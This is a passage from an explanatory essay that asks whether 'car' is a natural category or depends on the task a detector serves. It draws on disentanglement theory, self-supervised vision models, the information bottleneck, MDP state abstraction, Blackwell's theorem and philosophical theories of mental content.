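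The theorem shows that a learner needs weights of some kind, but not that they must come from a task. A network's design favours some patterns over others before anyone chooses a task. If the structure of the world led many different learners to the same weights, "car" could be what some researchers call a natural abstraction.

### Can a network find the separate causes of an image?

The image a detector receives depends on the kind of vehicle, the angle, the lighting and other factors. These factors are called latent variables because the detector can only infer them. If a network could learn to represent each one separately, which researchers call a "disentangled" representation, it could compare vehicles regardless of angle and lighting. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled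 data cannot guarantee such a representation in general.

Suppose that only two quantities vary between images. One, *z*₁, runs from a low sedan to a tall van, and the other, *z*₂, is the viewing angle. Both follow a standard normal distribution and are independent. Now define two new quantities:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / √2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √2.

Like *z*₁ and *z*₂, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A program that converts *u*₁ and *u*₂ back to *z*₁ and *z*₂ before drawing produces the same images, equally often, as one that starts from *z*₁ and *z*₂. But increasing *u*₁ alone both makes the vehicle taller and turns it. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair of quantities produced them, even with unlimited data.

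The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent quantities with a probability density. Every such set has infinitely many alternatives that have the same distribution but mix all the original quantities together. A representation that separates one set must therefore mix another, and unlabelled images give no reason to prefer either set. Locatello and colleagues point out that this also holds for distributions without the normal distribution's rotational symmetry, such as uniform ones. The proof puts no limits on how the quantities produce images, though most engineers would assume some limits for photographs.

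They also tested existing methods in practice, training over 12,000 models with six methods on seven collections of images, one of which, *Cars3D*, consisted of cars. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. All seven collections were artificial, but that should have made the task easier.

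*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that a learner needs explicit supervision, implicit supervision or built-in assumptions. Later proofs add one of these. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues assume that the learner also observes something like the time or a class label, and that the hidden quantities are independent once this is known. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that differ in only some of these quantities. Two frames of a video could form such a pair, since a car may turn between them but its category stays the same. Someone still has to decide which frames to pair, even though the car needs no label.

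The theorem concerns continuous quantities, not yes-or-no ones such as being a car. The two descriptions in the example predict exactly the same collection of images, so if the images fall into separate groups, they do so under both. A learner that can't identify the causes of an image may therefore still be able to find the groups.

### Bleggs and rubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries* is about what we want to know when we ask which group something belongs to. In its example, a factory worker sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes so the factory can get the metal inside them. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, but the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes normally do. Nearly all bleggs glow in the dark, whichever metal they contain.

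Suppose an ordinary-looking blegg turns out to contain palladium. The worker should put it in the rube bin but expect it to glow like a blegg. Once the worker knows both facts, asking whether it is really a blegg would reveal nothing more. Yudkowsky argues that this question stands in for different queries on different occasions, and that without some query we would have no reason to ask it. Similarly, the search engine should return the towed sedan, and the traffic predictor should not predict that it will drive off, but neither task requires deciding whether it is really a car.

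The parable also supports the opposing view. The worker can predict the glow from the colour and shape because these properties occur together regardless of what the factory pays for. Zack M. Davis defended categories on this basis in the discussion of *Blegg Mode*, his sequel to the parable. A commenter had objected that the worker only needs to choose the bin with the higher expected value, given what can be observed about each object, so categories are helpful shortcuts at best. Davis largely accepted this, but replied that anyone with limited computing power needs shortcuts, and that the distribution of objects affects which ones work.

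He asked readers to imagine a different factory, where colour, shape and metal are still correlated but many objects are bluish-purple rounded cubes or reddish-purple squarish eggs. The worker would need a scoring rule with a threshold for each decision, and many objects would fall close to any threshold, on both sides. In Yudkowsky's factory, nearly every object lies near the centre of one of two clusters, with a lot of empty space between them. A boundary in that space works for questions about metal, glow and most other properties, and moving it slightly changes the category of almost no objects.

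The number of clusters can depend on what the worker measures. In "Blegg Mode", somebody has altered rubes to look like bleggs. By colour, shape and texture there are still two clusters, but measuring hardness, glow and metal reveals a third. Similarly, the painted sedan clusters with cars in camera images but with patches of road in lidar scans. Some distinctions matter even when the sensors don't pick them up. Another commenter gave the example of uranium-235 and uranium-238, which people need to tell apart whether or not that is easy. A fire crew may need to know whether a hatchback runs on a battery, even if a camera image doesn't show it.

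### Which factory do cars come from?

Ordinary cars seem closer to Yudkowsky's factory. "Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects" also compared different objects by the whole path each one's images trace as it turns, rather than by single images. The three car models formed one cluster, the aeroplanes another, and a dog and a zebra a third. These clusters required no category labels, although the researchers had to group the images by object before comparing the paths. Three cars, two of them a Koenigsegg and a Porsche, are also too few to show whether there is a gap between cars and vans.

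There may not be much of a gap in shape between cars and vans. *Renewing the respect for similarity* describes how fairly similar shapes, such as those of a duck, a goose and a chicken, can turn into one another through intermediate forms that still make sense. A designer could draw such a series from a hatchback through a people carrier to a van. Clustering depends on how many vehicles of each intermediate shape are on the road. The three common size ranges among Waymo's vehicles suggest that vehicles aren't evenly spread. But American fuel-economy rules reward manufacturers for moving a model just across the line between cars and trucks, which tends to put vehicles where a boundary should be.

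The scale of measurement also affects how dense a cluster looks. Stretching the scale for length in one place and compressing it in another can flatten a peak in the number of vehicles, but it cannot fill a gap that contains no vehicles. An empty gap is therefore better evidence than a crowded centre for a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. There is something close to an empty gap between sedans and bicycles, but probably not between cars and light vans. Sensor data could then give a detector a good reason to group sedans together without determining where the category ends.

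### What a network learns without labels

Self-supervised networks offer a practical test because they learn from images without labels. A well-known example is DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). DINO trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. It cuts each photograph into several large and small pieces, called crops, and alters their colours and sharpness. The student receives all the crops, and the teacher receives only the large ones. Training adjusts the student to make its output for one crop match the teacher's output for another, while the teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's.

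This training procedure uses no labels for cars or any other category. Yet Caron and colleagues found that parts of the trained network respond along the outlines of objects. After training, they classified new photographs by comparing them with the most similar labelled ones, and a small version of DINO was right 78.3% of the time on ImageNet's thousand categories. This is strong evidence that much of what separates familiar categories is present in unlabelled photographs.

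But the training procedure does specify what to ignore. If the network is trained to produce the same output for a crop of a car's wheel and a recoloured crop of the whole car, it must treat differences in size, position and colour as unimportant. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, a network trained this way recovers whatever the alterations leave unchanged, so the engineer who chooses the alterations also chooses what counts as content.

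Several experiments vary these choices. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) tested SimCLR, which also learns by matching altered versions of a photograph. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet was about 33% when they only cropped the photographs and about 56% when they also changed the colours. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without the colour changes a network can match them without learning about shape. But Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that a network trained to ignore colour may do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones. A service looking for a stolen red car would want cars of different colours to count as less similar, even though training with colour changes improved accuracy on ImageNet.

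Whether to treat different views of an object as similar is another choice. *Transfer of View-manifold Learning to Similarity Perception of Novel Objects* (2017) describes OPnet, a network trained to do so. The researchers scored how tightly each object's views clustered relative to their distance from other objects in the same category. OPnet scored 0.535 on objects it had not seen before, while AlexNet, which had learned from category labels, scored 0.328. AlexNet tended to group images by view first and object second, much as the pixel comparison did with the sedan and the van.

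A different training method can produce the opposite grouping. *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (2024) adds information to SimCLR about the action that led from one view to the next, such as turning the object. For chairs and deer, only this version of SimCLR gave similar representations to different objects seen from the same direction. None of the methods did so for balls, which look alike from every side, or for aeroplanes, whose features vary a lot. Grouping by viewing direction might be more useful than OPnet's grouping for a driving system that needs to know which way each vehicle is facing.

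The photographs also reflect human choices. Pinto and colleagues observed that in most Caltech-101 images, a person decided how to frame the object. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that training on crops benefits from this framing. Two crops of a photograph with one car in the middle probably both show the car, while two crops of a street may show a car and a pedestrian, which the network then learns to treat as alike. They also found that cropping taught networks to cope with partly hidden objects but not with changes of viewpoint.

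Later versions of DINO are trained on far more images, but those images are still selected. Researchers built the training set for DINOv2, the backbone that RF-DETR starts from, by searching a large pool of web images for ones that resembled existing research collections, including a collection of car photographs sorted by make and model. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained its successor, *DINOv3*, on about 1.7 billion images chosen from a pool roughly ten times as large. They used automatic clustering to balance the selection, but again added images similar to those in existing research collections. These networks are trained without a "car" label, but people's earlier decisions about which cars to photograph and include in those collections affected which images were used.

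Some of these choices matter less at this scale. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 without changing colours or resizing the crops. With enough images and training, the results came close to those of the usual method. This weakens the claim that engineers have to train a network to ignore colour before it can recognise objects. The training still used crops, so the network learned to treat parts of the same photograph as belonging together.

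Even a network that separates objects very well does not determine which of its groups is "car". Images of one sedan can form a group within images of sedans, which can form a group within images of vehicles. An engineer who wants a car detector has to choose one of these levels, usually by supplying labelled examples. A few examples may be enough for sedans, but the engineer still has to decide whether borderline cases such as vans and pickups count as cars.

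## How can dependence on the task be stated exactly?

An engineer deciding whether vans count as cars will probably ask what the detector is for. It is harder to say exactly how the answer depends on that purpose. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) give a definition that can be used to state this dependence. They study what happens when engineers reuse a trained network's encoder, the part that turns an image into a representation, for new tasks. Their definition also fits a car detector whose output goes to several consumers.

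### The coarsest description that serves every task

Let a task *h* be a function that has an answer *h*(*x*) for every input *x*, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle" for a camera image. Given a family *H* of tasks, two inputs are equivalent if every task in the family has the same answer for both:

*x* ~ *x*′ if and only if *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*′) for every *h* in *H*.

Suppose the inputs are grouped so that each task in the family has the same answer for every member of a group. A description that assigns each input to its group is then a sufficient state, meaning that it keeps every distinction the tasks need. Anyone who knows an input's group can find the answer to each task without seeing the image.

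An input's group is also the coarsest sufficient state. Suppose another sufficient description has the same value for two inputs. Every task's answer can be worked out from that description, so every task has the same answer for both inputs, which makes them equivalent and puts them in the same group. The other description can therefore divide a group further but never merges two groups. Two coarsest descriptions can differ only in the groups' labels.

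Adding tasks can split groups of equivalent inputs but never merge them. If two inputs are equivalent for the larger family of tasks, every task in it, including the original ones, has the same answer for both. The inputs were therefore already equivalent for the smaller family. A new task that needs no new distinction leaves the groups unchanged.

Another consequence is that a rule working only from a detector's representation can't recover distinctions the representation has lost. Suppose a van and a sedan have identical representations, but a task needs different answers for them. The rule receives the same input for both, so it gives the same answer and is wrong about at least one. More labelled examples or a larger program won't help, although a second sensor might. The same holds for distinctions that the camera never captured, such as the one Manitoba's insurer draws between identical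 vans.

How much this matters depends on how often the merged inputs occur. If 90% of the inputs with a certain value are sedans and 10% are vans, the best rule is to answer "sedan", which is wrong for 10% of them. Meng and colleagues show that averaging this unavoidable error over all the values gives the lowest error rate that any rule can reach. A detector for a car park with a height barrier could merge sedans and tall vans with almost no extra errors, because tall vans rarely get in.

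### The six objects again

The six objects from the first section were (a) a moving sedan, (b) a parked sedan, (c) a towed sedan, (d) a painted sedan, (e) a burnt-out shell and (f) a delivery van. The groups depend on which tasks are in the family:

| Tasks in the family | Groups |
|---|---|
| Is it a solid obstacle? | {a, b, c, e, f}, {d} |
| and: could it move off under its own control? | {a, b, f}, {c, e}, {d} |
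| and: should a picture search for "car" return it? | {a, b}, {c, e}, {d}, {f} |
| and: is it an abandoned wreck to remove? | {a, b}, {c}, {d}, {e}, {f} |
| and: does it occupy a parking bay? | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d}, {e}, {f} |

The first three tasks together need four groups, but a detector that reports only "car" or "not car" makes two. It can serve at most one of the tasks without error, because each task divides the objects differently. An engineer who believes in a single category "car" can accept this, having always expected consumers to add other information. But if the braking program receives only the word "car", it needs its own sensor to tell the painted sedan from a solid one.

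The last two tasks separate the objects that were still grouped together. Only the shell (e) is a wreck for the city to remove, and only the parked sedan (b) takes up a bay. With all five tasks in the family, the coarsest sufficient state is a list of the six objects. Adding tasks therefore leads towards a full description of everything in the camera's view, but it doesn't pick out a category. To put several objects under one word, somebody still has to decide which differences to ignore. With four groups there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose which ones to call "car", and with six there are 64, the number Watanabe's theorem started from.

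*Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) runs into the same difficulty. It finds concepts by intersecting the groups that the best policies for several tasks produce. The number of possible tasks may be unlimited, so the number of groups may be too. The method relies on the tasks of interest being similar enough that large groups remain after the intersection.

A defender of a natural category could fairly object that the parking question separates a parked sedan from a moving one because of where they are, even though a sedan doesn't become a different kind of thing when it parks. The definition treats all distinctions alike, whether they concern what an object is or only its present situation. The sufficient state therefore specifies exactly what a detector must preserve, but explaining what "car" means requires a further reason to count some distinctions and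 not others.

### Changing the verdict without changing the definition

Two detectors with the same concept of a car can also label the same object differently, because their thresholds can differ. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein's threshold is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the penalty for a false alarm and *M* is the penalty for a miss.

Suppose a camera image shows a shape in fog that has a 0.3 probability of being a car. For a braking system, a false alarm might have a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 100. Reporting a car then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and ignoring the shape has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the system should report a car. It should do so whenever the probability is above 1/101, or about 0.01. For an image search engine whose users dislike irrelevant pictures, a false alarm might have a loss of 4 and a miss a loss of 1. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8,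 so the search engine should leave the picture out. The two systems can reach these different decisions with the same definition of "car" and the same probability estimate.

When the fog lifts, the probability moves close to 0 or 1 and the two systems agree. More evidence would not resolve a disagreement over the burnt-out shell, because it is already clearly visible. Someone who sees only the detectors' outputs may find it hard to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, since a detector with a low threshold and a detector with a broad definition both report many cars.

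An engineer can also account for the costs by changing the mix of training examples. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how much the proportion of negative examples must change for an ordinary learning method to make the right decisions under given costs. He also argued that such changes have little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. With those methods, an engineer would do better to estimate the probability first and then apply the costs.

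The threshold rule has two conditions. The first, stated in lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistical learning group in Munich, is that the probability is correct. A detector's score may not meet this condition. For example, scores for distant cars are often too low. The second condition is that a mistake is equally bad for every car. If hitting a truck is worse than hitting a sedan, a single probability of "car" is not enough for a braking system that counts both as cars. The sufficient state must then also distinguish trucks from sedans.

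### Keeping only some of the information

Under the exact definition, two inputs are equivalent if they have the same answers, but many tasks have only probable answers. A traffic predictor, for example, can only estimate the probability that a driver is about to pull out. Two images could count as equivalent when they give exactly the same probability, but hardly any two images do. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out that most probability distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, the statistical counterpart of a coarsest sufficient state.

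The information bottleneck is a method for such cases. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from a signal *X* and a second quantity *Y* that somebody wants to predict from it. They look for a compressed description *T* of the signal that minimises

*I*(*T*; *X*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term measures how much detail the description keeps, and the second measures how much of that detail helps to predict *Y*. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best description puts every input into a single group, and as β grows it can become more detailed.

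The task enters through *Y*, which the formula does not specify. In an example from Tishby and colleagues, the input is recorded speech, and *Y* is the words if the task is transcription or the speaker's identity if the task is recognising who is talking.

For a traffic predictor, *Y* might be whether a vehicle will be moving ten seconds from now. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for a moving sedan, 0.90 for a moving van and 0.10 for a parked sedan, and that all three are equally common. When vehicles are merged into a group, the method measures the information lost about *Y* by how much the group's probability differs from those of its members. Merging the moving sedan with the moving van gives a probability of 0.925 and loses about 0.007 bits per vehicle in the group. Merging the moving sedan with the parked one loses about 0.62 bits, roughly ninety times as much. A predictor with limited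 capacity should therefore group the moving sedan with the van and keep the two sedans apart, which is nearly the opposite of what a picture search needs.

The method works less well when the answers are certain. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, examined the case in which the input determines *Y*, as it does for the six objects. If the six are equally common, the answer to "is it a solid obstacle?" provides 0.65 bits. A description that keeps exactly this answer scores 0.65 − β × 0.65, while one that merges everything scores 0. Merging everything is therefore best when β is below 1, and keeping the whole answer is best when β is above 1. No value of β makes a partial description the only best one.

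Some partial descriptions achieve the best possible tradeoff between detail and prediction but may still be of little use. A detector that gave the correct answer half the time, at random, and nothing otherwise would keep half of the relevant information and no irrelevant detail. It would be optimal by the measure of the information bottleneck, but too unreliable for driving.

### Sorting situations by what to do

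The braking questions so far have had yes-or-no answers, but a robotaxi also has to choose actions, and each action affects what it can do next. Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which consist of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings together earlier methods of merging states in these models and defines five kinds of abstraction.

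Several of them use *Q**(*s*, *a*), the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose a robotaxi finds one of five objects in its lane and can brake or drive on. The values are stipulated:

| Object in the lane | *Q** of braking | *Q** of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| burnt-out shell | −2 | −100 |
| stalled sedan | −2 | −100 |
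| stalled truck | −2 | −150 |
| sedan about to pull away | −1 | −100 |
| painted sedan | −2 | 0 |

The five abstractions differ in what two states must have in common before an agent may merge them. From the strictest to the most permissive, they are:

| Abstraction | What merged states must share | Groups in the example |
|---|---|---|
| model | the immediate reward of every action, and its chances of leading to each group of states | depends on what happens next |
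| *Q*^π | the value of every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | depends on what happens next |
| *Q** | the value of every action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | 4: the shell and the stalled sedan merge |
| *a** | the best action and its value | 3: the stalled truck joins them |
| π* | the best action | 2: everything except the painted sedan merges |

Even with one vehicle, one set of rewards and the same five objects, several ways of drawing the boundaries are defensible. A category for choosing between braking and driving on can include both the truck and the sedan that is about to pull away. If the system must also estimate how bad a collision would be, it has to keep the truck separate. Describing a detector as "for braking" therefore doesn't fully determine its categories.

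*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists what each abstraction guarantees. Under the first four, the best policy for the merged states is also best for the original states, but under π* it may not be. In the example, braking is the best response to both the shell and the sedan about to pull away, but it is worth −2 in one case and −1 in the other. A planner that merged them could misjudge whether the robotaxi should have chosen this lane.

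Walsh and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small grid world in which each state consists of two coordinates, a colour, and a counter. The *Q** abstraction kept the colour and both coordinates, *a** kept only the coordinates, and π* kept only one coordinate. π* gave the smallest description, but planning with it did not produce the best policy.

The guarantees also assume that the agent doesn't act on the details it is supposed to ignore. According to Li and colleagues' original theorem, the model abstraction implies the *Q*^π abstraction for any policy, but *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample with a policy that depends on irrelevant features. A robotaxi might group red and blue cars together because they behave identically. If its policy were to brake only for red ones, it would do much worse behind blue ones, so the two colours would have different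 values under that policy even though the cars present the same danger.

### When does one detector serve every consumer?

A company that sells one detector to many customers may want a representation that is at least as good as a competitor's for every purpose. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s when this is possible. In the statement of the theorem in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three conditions on two sources of information, σ and σ′, are equivalent:

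1. σ′ is a garbled version of σ, so that σ′ = *K*σ for some table *K* of probabilities.
2. Every decision strategy that is achievable with σ′ is also achievable with σ.
3. Every decision-maker who weighs up probabilities and losses does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever the prior beliefs and whatever the losses.

Suppose detector A reports "sedan", "van" or "neither", and detector B reports "car" or "not car". B's reports are distributed as if someone had replaced A's "sedan" with "car", "neither" with "not car", and "van" with either "car" or "not car" according to a coin toss. The table *K* lists these replacements. A customer who owns A can imitate B by making the replacements in *K*, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains the general case. So no customer has a reason to prefer B for its information, although B may be cheaper or faster.

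Conversely, if σ′ is not a garbled version of σ, then σ′ does strictly better in some decision problem, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves. For many pairs of detectors, each is better for some customer, so Blackwell's ordering is only partial.

A detector that provides more bits can be worse for a particular task. Suppose again that the six objects are equally common. One detector reports whether an object could move off under its own control, which provides 1 bit because three objects could and three could not. Another reports whether the object is solid, which provides only 0.65 bits. The second is better for a braking system because it lets the system avoid all mistakes. With the first, the best the system can do is assume that everything is solid, which is wrong for the painted sedan. The first detector is better for the traffic predictor.

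The raw sensor signal is at least as good as any representation computed from it, because the computation is a kind of garbling. So if a detector has to serve every conceivable decision, it is safest to pass on everything the camera recorded. This agrees with what happened to the six objects as the family of tasks grew. Blackwell's theorem gives a reason to keep distinctions, but a category has to discard some.

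### A test with matched networks

These results concern what is possible in principle, but Meng and colleagues also tested whether networks that do equally well on one task can differ in how useful they are for others. They trained networks in pairs. One network learned only the original task, called the source task, while the other also learned to predict an additional label containing distinctions they expected later tasks to need. After training, they removed the part of each network that produced answers to the source task, froze the encoder, and fitted a new decision rule to its output.

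On *CIFAR-100*, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, nine such pairs of networks differed by an average of only 0.0036 in performance on the source task. But when the new rules were learned from few labelled examples, the networks trained with the additional label scored 0.1718 higher.

A second test on *CIFAR-100* varied how fine the additional label was. The photographs belong to broad classes, each containing five narrower ones, and the label ranged from distinguishing none of the five to distinguishing all of them. As the label became finer, average performance on new tasks rose from 0.267 to 0.321 for one network design and from 0.281 to 0.326 for another. Someone building a car detector would face a similar choice between labeling only "vehicle" and also distinguishing sedans, pickups and vans.

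The extra label did not help with every new task. On *Shapes3D*, a collection of computer-generated scenes, all the networks reached perfect validation accuracy on the source task. But when labels were scarce, the networks trained with the extra label did slightly worse than the others, by 0.037, across 1,004 new rules. The ordering can therefore reverse when later tasks need different distinctions.

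More labelled examples also reduced the differences. In an experiment where the new tasks did depend on the additional label, training with that label gave an advantage of 0.1715 with few examples and 0.0241 with the full set, and the second figure was uncertain enough that the true advantage could be zero. The encoders stayed frozen throughout, so the ordinary networks had probably kept much of the necessary information in a form that takes more examples to use. This is a milder problem than the irrecoverable loss that the theory describes.

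Information can be fully preserved and still be unusable. The researchers scrambled a frozen representation with reversible transformations that varied from image to image, and performance on new tasks fell from 0.4096 to 0.0154. When they undid the transformations, it returned to 0.4096. A similar problem would arise if a detector's code for "van" in one frame meant "sedan" in the next, and the braking program had no information about which meaning applied.

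### What the exact definition leaves out

The definition leaves out what the consumer can compute. Suppose a representation records whether a car is facing the camera and whether it is reversing. The car is approaching if exactly one of these is true. A program that can only add up weighted cues and compare the total with a threshold will get at least one of the four combinations wrong. Meng and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that such a program can do better with a less informative representation that contains only the answer. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that consumers can apply any rule.

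Graded membership is also hard to accommodate. If a pickup is a car to some degree, the tasks could have numbers as answers instead of yes or no. The definition would still apply, but almost every object would be in a group of its own. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, address a similar problem in decision-making, where exact abstractions are useless if no two situations are exactly alike. They merge situations that are nearly the same.

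But "nearly the same" doesn't by itself divide objects into groups. If a hatchback is a car to degree 0.90, a people carrier to degree 0.82 and a small van to degree 0.74, a tolerance of 0.1 allows the people carrier to be grouped with either the hatchback or the van, but doesn't allow those two to be grouped together, so someone still has to decide where the people carrier belongs. The information bottleneck allows an object to belong to two groups with different probabilities, but a 60% probability of being labelled "car" is different from being a car to degree 0.6.

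The definition also doesn't account for how much data is needed to learn the distinctions. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) studies how to choose between abstractions when data are limited. A fine abstraction can represent the world more accurately, but a coarse one needs fewer examples to estimate well. A developer with only a few hundred pictures of police vehicles might reasonably merge them with cars even if the task would benefit from a separate category. The *nuScenes* developers made a similar decision when they left rare categories out of their detection contest.

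These formal statements all start from a list of tasks, so perhaps their most serious omission is tasks that nobody has thought of. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) observes that several related methods likewise fix their questions in advance. Walsh and colleagues try to prepare for new tasks by keeping every feature that was relevant to any earlier one. They acknowledge that this may fail if the earlier tasks were few or the new one is unusual.

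Another approach is to list what the tasks will ignore. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) describes the smallest representation that retains all the information needed for any task whose answers stay the same under chosen changes to the input. If an engineer chose changes of colour and camera angle, the representation would serve every task whose answers depend on neither, including tasks that nobody had foreseen. It could not be used to search for a stolen red car, because it would discard colour.

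## What makes a detector's output mean "car"?

A list of tasks determines which distinctions a detector has to keep, but not what its output means or when that output is wrong. Suppose a car park operator uses a network to count its customers' cars. The annotators left wrecks unmarked because attendants deal with them separately, so the trained network gives no output for wrecks. A shuttle company then buys a copy and connects it to an emergency brake without changing the weights. When a burnt-out wreck is in the shuttle's lane, the network gives no output, the brake doesn't engage, and the shuttle hits the wreck.

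Something has gone wrong, but whether the network made a mistake depends on what its silence meant. It may have meant that the road was clear, which was false, or that no customer's car was there, which was true, in which case the engineers were wrong to rely on it. The dispute is about the output's content, which is what the output is about and so what would make it correct or mistaken. Because the rewiring changed nothing inside the network, anyone who thinks the same silence was correct in the car park and mistaken on the road must hold that content depends partly on something outside the network.

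### Whatever sets it off

The simplest theory is that an output means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample in which a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Cats usually cause the person's "cat" state, but this time paper did. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person made no mistake.

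If a detector's output means whatever triggers it, then when a life-size picture of a sedan triggers a car detector, the output means "car or convincing picture of one". The detection then counts as correct, and so would any other mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the meaning contains an unwanted "or".

Under the causal theory, the detector was correct not to respond to the shell, because wrecks never trigger the network and so lie outside its content. But by the same reasoning, a badly trained detector that never responded to yellow cars would be making no mistake, because yellow cars would not be part of what its output meant.

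One solution is to say that the output means only what causes it in good conditions. That would exclude a haystack that looks like a car in fog, but not a painting of a sedan, which looks most like a car in good light. An engineer could define good conditions as those in which only cars trigger the detector, but that definition already assumes that the output means "car".

### The car or the light it reflects

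Even when a real car triggers the detector, every step in the chain from the car to the pixels also helps cause the output, including the pattern of light that reaches the camera. The distance problem is to explain why the output means the car and not something in the chain nearer to the detector, such as the light pattern. If the output meant the light pattern, it would be correct even for a painting of a sedan, because the pattern really is there.

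The philosopher Fred Dretske found the same problem in some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. This counts as an error if the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate sediment with little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state is clearly about the distant thing, rather than the nearby signals of it, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of signals could be what the state means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list does become fixed. A detector's list becomes fixed much sooner, when its engineers stop training it.

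The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI research organisation, has proposed a method that bears on both problems. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the method in a toy world, the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square to the right and one square down every four steps. Hypothetical scientists can't see the grid and have only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later.

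Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this pattern a hundred times as often. They guess that something is travelling between the sensors and train a model to predict the readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random and runs the rules. One explanation of the pattern is then that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear, nothing gets in the way, and the glider passes both sensors. To classify a new case, a glider detector checks whether those events took place in the model. If they didn't, the readings matched by coincidence or for some other reason. A glider is therefore something in the modelled world that causes the readings, so two matching readings are not enough to show that there was one.

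The disjunction problem returns if another pattern, called an acorn, occasionally triggers both sensors. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and acorns the rest. If the scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9%, one that leaves out acorns still passes, so ARC's method flags any case with an acorn as possibly not a glider. This works because acorns are rare. If one in ten of the "cars" in a detector's training data were paintings, the method could not exclude paintings in the same way.

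The distance problem also returns, this time as a risk of including causes that are too remote. The explanation covers how gliders normally form, so the method might reject a good glider that came from an unusual source. ARC suggests picking out the latest common cause of both sensors' firing. For a car detector with a camera and lidar, the factory is a common cause of both signals, but the car is a later one. The light entering the camera is later still, but it does not cause the lidar's reading. ARC is unsure whether the idea will work, partly because it has not defined "explanation" precisely enough. The method might also flag every new case, because each has some feature that was rare in training, and an explanation restricted to cases without that feature would still cover nearly all the training data.

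A burnt-out shell has a car's size and outline but no glass, paint or lights. A detector built on ARC's method would probably flag it as possibly not a car, so it would not be a mistake for the counter to leave it out. For a braking system, though, a flag could be more useful than no output, because the system could slow down for anything unusual.

### A frog and its food

Many philosophers explain content by function, because a thing can fail to perform its function, whereas a cause can't be mistaken. They usually take a thing's function to be whatever selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is a heart's function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges. These neurons misrepresent if they fire when there is no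 edge or fail to fire when there is one.

Training selects a detector, as do the engineers who decide which networks to keep. Philosophers of mind usually want a selection process that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, because they are trying to explain where intentions get their content. A detector may get its content from the people who built it, but we would still need to work out what that content is.

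Dretske held that a state represents what selection recruited it to indicate. On that view, the network's output is about customers' cars, and the network was correct not to output "car" when shown the shell. But Dretske's strict definition of indicating requires that, during recruitment, the state occur only when the thing it indicates is present, so a detector that raised even one false alarm in training would not qualify.

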